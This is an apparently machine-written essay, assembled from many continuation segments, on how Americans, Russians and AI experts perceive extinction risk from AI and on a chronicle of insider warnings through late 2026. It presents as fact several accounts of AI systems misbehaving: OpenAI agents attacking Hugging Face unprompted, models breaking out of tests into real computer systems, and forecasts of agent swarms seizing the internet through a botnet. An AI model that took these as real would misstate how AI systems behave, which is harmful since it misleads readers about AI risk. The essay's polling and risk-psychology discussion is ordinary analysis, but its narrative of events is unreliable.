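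Many Americans and Russians fear that humans will lose control of AI. In the YouGov poll of October 2025, 63 percent of Americans thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, according to SmarterArticles. In a November 2026 online poll of 1,800 Russian adults, 59 percent called such fears justified rather than exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*. Older Russians were more worried, with 68 percent of those over 60 calling the fears justified compared with 49 percent of those under 30.

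### Fear and political priority

Most people who think AI will probably wipe out humanity don't treat it as a leading political issue. In The Argument's poll, 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of voters called extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 percent who called extinction likely and did put AI there.

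About 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction (2 out of 27) therefore ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with between 5 and 6 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these numbers imprecise, but voters who said AI will probably end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to see it as a priority.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, after which opinion could change quickly. He compares it with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. If he is right, the 6 percent is a poor predictor of how voters would behave after an AI disaster. The poll also predates the insiders' warnings of September 2026.

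A less flattering explanation is that many of the 27 percent don't fully believe what they told the pollster. Respondents lose nothing by calling extinction likely in a survey, and some may have been expressing a general dislike of AI. Others may believe it but see no way to vote on it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans in the AP-NORC poll of October 2026 thought either major party was better at handling AI. When naming top issues, voters also had to weigh AI against everything else they care about, and a person can worry about a distant catastrophe but still name this month's rent.

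SmarterArticles points to a similar puzzle in everyday behaviour. In the YouGov poll in which 53 percent of Americans thought AI would probably destroy humanity, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. I don't think this shows insincerity, because giving up a chatbot would deprive the user of something useful and make no noticeable difference to whether humanity survives. That excuse is much weaker for insiders who put the risk at 10 percent and keep building AI, because their work has more effect on the outcome.

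### How divided the experts are

Comparing "the experts" with "the public" hides how much the experts disagree. In the AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment below 10 percent, while a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. People with almost any view on existential risk can find thousands of experts who share it.

Researchers also disagree about where the technology stands. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, while 52.4 percent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Asked whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4 percent found this very plausible, 33.3 percent somewhat plausible, and 7.8 percent not at all plausible. Two researchers who agree on how dangerous such a system would be can still give very different estimates of the risk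 if one thinks self-improvement is decades away and the other thinks it has begun.

Some of the disagreement is about which danger matters most. Scher told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". LeCun thinks talk of an AI takeover is overblown. He calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because he expects AI to filter most of the information people receive. If he is right, rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow might increase that danger, which is one reason some sceptics resist regulation aimed at preventing extinction.

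LeCun's concern was among the most common on MIT's expert panel. When panel members named their top three risks, 26.8 percent chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5 percent the centralisation of power, and 22.1 percent disinformation. No risk was chosen by as many as a third of the panel. IDM also reports that the experts thought cost-effective precautions would reduce all 24 risks, but that five would still have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

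### Outside standards and a slower pace

Americans tend to agree that someone other than AI companies should set the safety rules, though they disagree about almost everything else on AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Ninety-one percent thought it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

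The 86 percent figure is more informative than most such figures because the question included a downside. It left out the downside that opponents of regulation raise most often, losing ground to China. Including it might have reduced support, but probably not below half. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to focus on competing with China, far fewer than wanted it to keep AI under human control.

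Nobody seems to have asked experts Quinnipiac's question about independent standards. The closest evidence is Pew's finding that 56 percent of experts worried more about regulation being too weak than too strict. Twenty-one percent weren't sure, so among experts too, supporters of stronger regulation greatly outnumbered opponents.

Both groups also lean towards a slower pace, the public more strongly. When Quinnipiac offered people four options for what AI companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In the Cybernews survey, close to 40 percent of researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace, according to Alliancy. In total, 77 percent of the public and about 55 percent of researchers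 wanted a slowdown or a halt. The options weren't identical, and the researchers' figure comes from 103 people, but the 22-point difference is probably too large to be just chance.

Some insiders want a slower pace too, including Amodei, who called for one in September 2026. The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, on the grounds that no company or country can easily slow down alone. It doesn't call for a slowdown itself, so someone who opposes one today but wants the option later could sign it.

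People can agree on standards without agreeing on who should enforce them. President Trump has relied on voluntary arrangements, including one that lets US intelligence agencies examine new models before release, whereas the 86 percent in Quinnipiac's poll wanted a requirement. A regulator would have to enforce that requirement, but in Pew's survey most of the public and most of the experts had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively. Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats (70 percent compared with 54 percent), but Pew surveyed them in August 2024, when a Democrat was president.

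## Why people close to the technology judge its risks differently

AI experts are on average far more hopeful than the public about what AI will do for jobs and daily life, yet some of the people building the most capable models think AI may kill everyone. Explanations of the experts' optimism often don't account for this alarm, so each one needs checking against both.

### What insiders see first

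Axios reports that staff at frontier AI companies work with new models weeks before the public does, and see early results from models still in training months ahead. So they may be warning about progress that nobody outside can see. Axios contrasts a mid-career manager, who uses AI for searches and better emails and doesn't understand the fuss, with an Anthropic data scientist who watches models improve all day and discusses them on evenings and weekends with equally absorbed friends.

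The evidence that early access to models caused insiders' alarm is poor. If it had, people with similar access should roughly agree, their worry should start after they get that access, and the public should catch up once the models come out. But LeCun worked at Meta and isn't worried, while Yampolskiy, a university researcher, is almost certain of catastrophe. Altman wrote about the danger of superhuman AI in February 2015, before OpenAI existed. And the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was the same in June 2026 as in 2023, although anyone can now use models far better than those insiders were testing in 2023.

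Early access may still explain when insiders speak out, or why those who were already worried become more so. A company could check this by asking staff to estimate the risks before and after they use a new model, but none seems to have published such a test.

### Why explaining more doesn't close the gap

The *information-deficit model* is the idea that people fear a technology because they don't understand it and would accept it if experts explained it better. Evidence that this applies to AI is mixed. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, and other research in which people with more technical competence trusted AI more.

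Experts who know more about AI risk aren't reliably less worried about it. Only 21 percent of the 111 experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them.

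The sociologist Brian Wynne made the best-known case against the deficit model in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on their hills. The government first said there was nothing to worry about, then in June banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, a measure expected to last about three weeks. Its scientists expected the soil to bind the caesium, as clay does, but much of the Cumbrian upland is acid peat, where plants keep absorbing caesium and sheep keep eating the plants. Restrictions on some farms lasted until 2012.

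The farmers knew less about radiation than the scientists did, but more about sheep. In one experiment, scientists spread a mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would reduce contamination in the animals grazing there. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in, which would spoil the results, and the scientists later abandoned the work. Many farmers also lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and remembered how secretive the authorities had been about it. These experiences gave them reasons to doubt official reassurances, and teaching them more about caesium would not have removed those reasons.

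People who distrust OpenAI because of how it treated departing staff are also using information, though it is about the company's conduct rather than how models work. Better explanations can correct particular mistakes, but as a general account, the deficit model treats distrust of an institution as ignorance of its technology. It also can't explain insiders' alarm, since insiders presumably know more about frontier models than anyone.

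### Who enters the field, and what the work does to them

Because of self-selection, people may already differ before they start work. Those who like computers study computer science, and those who fear superintelligence look for jobs preventing it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is an extreme case, because 269 of its 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Few people would choose that work if they thought the risk negligible, so we can't tell from the panel's alarm whether being close to AI makes people worry.

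Selection could explain both the hope and the alarm if enthusiasts are spread across the field and worriers are concentrated in safety teams. That makes it plausible but hard to refute, because it fits almost any result. Coxon resigned after only four months at Anthropic, which suggests that much of his worry predated the job, although a few months of watching a new model could also change someone's mind. A proper test would follow the same people from university into their jobs, but nobody seems to have done this for AI.

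If pay and career interests lead people to play down danger after they join a company, industry researchers should be less worried than equally knowledgeable academics. They are less worried about whether companies will develop AI responsibly, but the two groups gave the same median estimate of the risk of extinction.

The leaders, who have the most money at stake, also give some of the higher estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned odds of about 10 to 25 percent in interviews while continuing to develop AI. If pay were biasing their estimates, we'd expect lower ones, unless talk of danger helps sell the product. Money may influence what people do about a risk more than how large they say it is.

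Identity could raise or lower people's estimates of the risk. A new recruit at Anthropic who thinks worrying about extinction is silly may feel out of place, and so may a founder who does worry about it at a start-up where "doomer" is an insult. If identity matters, people doing the same job at different companies should give different estimates, and their estimates should move closer to their colleagues' over time. Nobody seems to have looked for either effect.

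### Dread and expected harm

In *psychometric* research on risk, psychologists ask people to rate many hazards on several scales and look for patterns in the ratings. Slovic summarised a decade of this work in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. A group of 15 risk specialists ranked it 20th. The specialists' ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard kills in a year, while lay people also took other factors into account.

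Slovic found that most of those other factors fell into two groups. *Dread* covers hazards that people feel they can't control, that could kill many at once, or whose risks fall on people who don't get the benefits. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Lay people rated nuclear power high on both. Dread better predicted how risky they thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

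Much about AI fits this description. The job losses fall on people who own no shares in OpenAI, and *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control. Slovic's work therefore suggests that the public should be more worried than experts, as it is on most questions. It might also suggest that worry should fade as AI becomes familiar, but the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans' views of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life. Their main complaint was that AI science causes unintended consequences. A year is a short time, but the lack of improvement is evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of worry.

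Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 Americans from a Pew survey into four groups by their views on AI. The most alarmed group made up 29 percent. The more concerned a group was about AI, the more seriously it rated dangers on local roads, such as speeding and drunk driving. AI's novelty and people's lack of control over it can't explain this pattern, because cars are familiar and drivers usually feel in control of them. Some people may just worry more than others, or choose stronger words in surveys.

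The contrast between emotional lay people and calculating experts is also weakly supported. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits that are related to how people judge risk. Demographic differences also complicate research on AI. In the survey by Brauner and colleagues, 78 percent of the experts were men and their median age was 36.5, while the public sample was about half men with a median age of 51.

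Experts who think in terms of expected harm can be more worried than the public. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, described in Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions*, experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. Polls of the public at about the same time ranked indoor air pollution, including radon, much lower. Radon, a natural gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, inspires little dread because no company makes it and it kills people one at a time.

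Extinction from AI may be a similar case. A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or about 67 years of road deaths worldwide at the current 1.19 million a year. Some insiders may reason this way, and anyone who takes both the 1 percent and the arithmetic seriously should be extremely worried, even though they think extinction is very unlikely. However, researchers can estimate deaths from radon by studying lung cancer, whereas the 1 percent is a guess about something that has never happened. Careful people can therefore choose very different probabilities and disagree enormously about the expected deaths, even if they do the same calculation.

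### Liking and benefit

The *affect heuristic* is a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by how they feel about it overall. The more beneficial people consider a technology, the less risky they usually think it is, even though there is no general reason for useful things to be safe. If anything, the dangerous activities that people tolerate tend to be useful, because people ban or give up the ones that aren't.

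Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested whether changing people's judgement of a technology's risks would change their judgement of its benefits, and vice versa. They asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short passage on only the risks or only the benefits of each technology, and rated both again. One passage described nuclear power's good safety record but not its benefits. Among the students who read it, the average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and the rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

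Many students didn't respond this way. The passages shifted the targeted rating in the intended direction in only half of the trials. In 45 percent of those successful trials, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts, while in 23 percent it moved the opposite way. In another experiment, Finucane and colleagues gave some of 54 Australian students only 5.2 seconds to make each rating, to make them rely more on feeling. The average correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a later replication of the passage experiment, again found a strong negative relationship between the two judgements.

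If AI experts use the same shortcut, their hopes for AI should make it seem safer to them. The survey by Brauner and colleagues allows a partial check. They asked 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI researchers, most of them also in Germany, to rate 15 developments drawn at random from a list of 71, such as "AI creates many jobs".

| Average rating, from −100 to 100 | Public | Academic experts |
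|---|---|---|
| Risk to me personally | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts did see more benefit and less risk. Brauner and colleagues emphasise that they also weighed the two differently. In a statistical model of overall value, benefit had about three times as much influence as risk among experts, but only twice as much among the public. The published equation for the experts is

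value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

and with the public's average ratings in it, the result is −20.1, almost exactly what the public actually answered. So the different weights explain practically none of the gap in overall value. The public would have been just as negative about AI if it had weighed risks and benefits as the experts do.

In the same equation, the difference in perceived benefit accounts for about 13 points of the gap and the difference in perceived risk for about 3. This supports the idea that experts are more hopeful mainly because they expect more good from AI, though "beneficial" and "positive overall" are similar enough that they may partly measure the same feeling. The risk question was also about the respondents personally, and a computer science professor may in fact have less to lose from AI than a translator.

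The heuristic explains the views of alarmed insiders much less well. Amodei believes roughly that AI will cure most diseases and that it has a one-in-five chance of ending in disaster. Someone who judged AI by a general feeling would be unlikely to believe both. Academic experts in the German survey also separated risk from benefit more than the public did, with a correlation of −0.30 compared with −0.64. Perhaps people who think about AI all day form more specific opinions about it. That needn't make them more alarmed, since these experts considered "AI will destroy humanity" less likely than the public did.

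### The certainty trough

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people at a middle distance from the work. The trough is the dip this makes in a graph of uncertainty against distance. His main example was the guidance systems of ballistic missiles. The people who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy knew how many assumptions had gone into them. Others in the missile programme, who used the figures without producing them, were the most confident. People who distrusted the programme, or backed a rival technology such as bombers, were the most doubtful.

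In AI, the people who train and test frontier models would correspond to the missile engineers. Those who build products on the models, invest in them or use them in their own research would be in the trough. Many of Pew's experts probably belong in this middle group. If so, the pattern would explain why the experts are hopeful, the public is wary and some insiders are frightened.

An engineer who doubted a missile's accuracy thought it might miss, but a researcher who doubts that anyone understands an AI model might conclude either that it is dangerous or that it is overrated. LeCun has spent his career producing knowledge about AI and sounds quite certain that it won't lead to human extinction.

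Research on climate modelling also casts doubt on the idea. Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers, and found that they were sometimes less able than some users to spot the shortcomings of their own models. She also found it hard to separate producers of knowledge from users. That would be at least as hard at Anthropic, where the data scientist whom Axios describes works on AI and uses it all day. No survey of AI opinion has recorded how far respondents are from the training of frontier models, so nobody knows whether the trough exists in AI.

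### Why AI differs from genetically modified food

Scientists have been much less worried than the public about genetically modified food, a gap that IPS Journal attributes more to trust than to knowledge. The public's view of AI's everyday effects fits that explanation. AI is unusual, though, in that several of its best-known builders fear it more than many outsiders do.

Genetic engineering had frightened insiders too at first. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to halt some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. The next year, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions for resuming the work. Governments relaxed the rules as years passed without the accidents people had feared. By the time genetically modified food reached shops in the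 1990s, biologists had two decades of reassuring experience. AI developers have no comparable experience with superintelligence, and in 2026 they saw their agents break out of tests and attack other companies.

The two fields also differ in how success relates to risk. A genetically modified tomato doesn't become more dangerous by working well, so a plant scientist can believe in the technology without fearing it. With AI, people fear the capability itself, so someone who expects AI to outthink every Nobel laureate has more to hope for and more to fear than someone who expects a better search engine. This would explain, as the affect heuristic can't, why Amodei is among both the most hopeful and the most worried people in the industry.

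OpenAI and Anthropic also grew partly out of a circle of people who already thought AI might be catastrophic, whereas seed companies had no similar origin among people who feared modified crops.

### Which explanations fit

Expected benefit best explains the optimism gap, and selection probably widens it. Some insiders are alarmed, most plausibly because people who expected AI to become extremely powerful, and therefore dangerous, went to work where it was being built. Early access may have made them more certain, and thinking in terms of expected deaths makes even a small chance of extinction seem urgent. Direct evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from the histories of a few well-known people.

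| Explanation | Experts' greater optimism | Alarm of some insiders | What nobody has tested for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Poor fit | May explain timing | Staff estimates before and after using a new model |
| Self-selection | Good fit | Good fit | Opinions before people enter the field |
| Pay, career and identity | Partial fit, mainly on trust in companies | Pay fits poorly; identity may fit | Estimates by shareholding, employer and length of service |
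| Dread and unfamiliarity, against expected harm | Partial fit | Fits if insiders accept even a small chance of extinction | Whether insiders reason this way |
| Affect heuristic | Good fit | Poor fit | Whether changing people's hopes for AI changes the risk they see |
| Certainty trough | Possible fit | Possible fit | Confidence by distance from frontier training |

A single anonymous survey of frontier company staff could help with several of these. It would need to collect people's estimates of the risk along with their team, employer, shareholding, access to unreleased models and the views they held before joining. People remember their past opinions unreliably, so questioning new recruits in their first week and again a year later would be better still.

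## How insiders' warnings have reached the public

Most people learn what AI insiders think only from letters, resignation posts and essays, and usually from the parts that journalists and politicians repeat. Insiders have issued public warnings several times since 2023. People who follow AI still refer to the early ones, but a junior researcher's post in September 2026 reached a far larger audience.

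### Letters and statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Few signatories worked at the companies that would have had to pause, and no company did. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* mentions that Elon Musk also signed. Four months after the letter, he announced his own AI company, xAI.

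Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own and had little ability to deceive, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction followed in May 2023. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the statement, though they had not signed the pause letter. They declared that the risk should be a global priority but didn't ask anyone to do anything in particular, so they could sign and keep training larger models, which their companies did. The statement probably made it easier for ministers to talk about extinction in public. That November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

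In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Nanda signed by name, while six others stayed anonymous. The news about OpenAI's exit agreements was only weeks old, and the signatories wanted freedom to speak rather than a slower pace. They asked the companies to:

- stop enforcing promises not to criticise them;
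- set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and outside experts;
- allow open criticism;
- leave staff unpunished if they went public after other channels had failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't help them much, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

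Far more insiders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The letter asked the US government only for tools to make a later slowdown possible, so, as in 2023, senior people signed a request that didn't require them to change their own plans. It may have mattered most inside the industry, because Amodei linked to it six weeks later and used its title for his own proposal.

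### Resignations and leaders' essays

Someone who resigns can warn the public without first agreeing on a text with a thousand colleagues, and gives journalists a person to write about. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks. He said he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did, and he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent.

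Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both stayed in the industry, with Leike joining Anthropic within weeks and Sutskever founding a company that aims to build superintelligence safely. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic's safeguards team.

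Chief executives have more control over how their warnings reach the public. In January 2026 Amodei gave Axios his 38-page essay *The Adolescence of Technology* before he published it, so a news summary was ready when the essay came out. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, whom two hobbits try to rouse while an army cuts down his forest. Few people outside politics and the industry will read essays this long, so most of the public will see only what journalists pick out.

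### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from a huge body of text. His most widely shared claim, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, was that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon added that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express more fear in private. He urged researchers at the companies to demand different conditions, and suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable (NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes the thread at length).

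Coxon's complaint was narrower than his most famous line suggests. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he didn't accuse either company of faking it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that any company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

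Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. He wrote that the risk from present models was low, but that he worried about superintelligence arising from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". The signatories of the 2024 letter had wanted this kind of open criticism from serving staff.

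Members of Congress responded within a day and a half. According to Axios, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators. Most of these politicians already wanted tighter rules, and Coxon gave them an occasion to call for those rules. More surprisingly, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

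#### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

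Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees. He compared this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

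Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei stressed that pacing didn't mean halting, so he was asking for less than Coxon had suggested.

Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. On Sunday he added that the companies needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Microsoft's Nadella supported independent auditors but didn't want a handful of companies controlling AI. Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

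David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also noted that Amodei was currently leading the race he proposed to slow.

Trump rejected the slowdown and dismissed the worries about AI as "a hoax", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. His former adviser Steve Bannon disagreed, and on 15 September he and Sanders headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington forum where speakers demanded much stronger regulation. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, then called for mandatory safeguards and testing, and blamed the lack of them on the industry's political donations. But there was little chance of a quick law because the House of Representatives was in recess until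 November, according to The Straits Times.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord resembles Amodei's first step. The White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small part of his third step.

#### October to December

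The second step remained mostly a matter for lawyers. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advised companies on how to cooperate without breaking competition law. It described Amodei's essay as the possible start of a new phase in the debate.

By the end of November, outside evaluators had begun working with Anthropic. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside each company. It would also limit the speed of development and prevent full recursive self-improvement. Nearly three months after Coxon resigned, the best-known proposal for a law was still an outline by the head of one of the companies he had criticised. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter rules, but considers Anthropic's idea of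 good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches. It promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The post's main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when the delay ends. The evaluators could perhaps confirm the delay, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

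### Why a junior researcher's post spread so far

Hinton, Sutskever and Leike were all much better known than Coxon. Yet Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views and Sharma's about 1 million in its first 48 hours, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Axios soon reported 142 million. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so one person can account for many views. Fortune (2026) was therefore wrong to report that Coxon's posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight". The counts cover different lengths of time, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

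Coxon wrote more plainly than Leike, whose complaint about products and safety culture could have come from an employee of almost any company. But Sharma also used dramatic language, and few people noticed.

Coxon's financial sacrifice isn't a good explanation for his post's reach either, because the post already had more than 100 million views when Axios published its interview with him. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. This may have made him more credible afterwards, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

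Support from colleagues probably helped more. A company can portray one departing employee as disgruntled or misinformed, especially after only four months in the job, but this is much harder when the head of its alignment team publicly agrees with him. Hubinger's reply also gave journalists a number to report and a second person to name.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against AI for other reasons, above all data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Polls and trackers showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that rapidly building data centres was not a good thing, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, had both moved to restrict them.

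People who already resent the industry may be more willing to believe its critics, but people mostly opposed data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 72 percent of those who opposed a data centre in their community cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

The summer's break-ins were more closely related to Coxon's warning. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and got into real computer systems. In 2023, Hinton had to ask people to imagine an AI system doing something dangerous that nobody had told it to do, whereas Coxon could point to a real example. He called such events "warning shots".

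Luck may also explain part of the difference. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on *availability cascades*, in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it and then repeat it, so others hear it more often. If a few large accounts happen to share a post early, it can set off a cascade that an almost identical post doesn't. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right or that Sharma was wrong.

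Three or four resignations are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed. The break-ins and Hubinger's support seem most likely to have mattered, because Sharma had neither.

### How journalists handled the warning

Most people heard about the post from news reports, which often left out its conditions. Coxon told CNN that there was no current risk of extinction because today's models weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Hubinger had called the present risk low. Someone who read only that AI could kill everyone by 2030 might have thought that ChatGPT was already dangerous enough to do it.

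Coxon also contradicted his own summary of what "the people building AI" believe by writing in the same thread that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes. His summary was about the colleagues he had talked to, most plausibly those at Anthropic, and there is no survey of company staff to check it against. Some reports made simpler mistakes. For example, NDTV opened its article by saying that he had spent three years at Anthropic, although the post it quoted mentioned both companies.

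An article in *Prospect*, a British magazine, makes the broader criticism that journalists asked remarkably few questions about where the claims came from, because they assumed that the people making the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked how anyone arrives at 10 percent, or why other researchers give much lower figures.

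The linguist Emily Bender told the magazine that news programmes treat industry insiders as the experts, whether hopeful or afraid, and put critics in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that regulations built around an imagined future would neglect the companies' power today. Neither objection shows that Hubinger's estimate is too high, but they do show why an interviewer who wants to test it needs guests from outside the companies as well as inside.

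Other commentators were angry. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport responded to Hubinger's post under the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* (Newport). Hubinger had made a prediction, not a threat, but the headline's objection is reasonable because his employer is helping to create the danger he described. A Fortune reporter who covers AI complained that yet another doomsday post had left the public anxious and "unsure what to do next". Coxon had addressed his appeal to researchers at the companies, so a worried reader with no influence over them could do little in response.

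### Whether public opinion changed

Several American pollsters had asked the same question before and after some of these warnings.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
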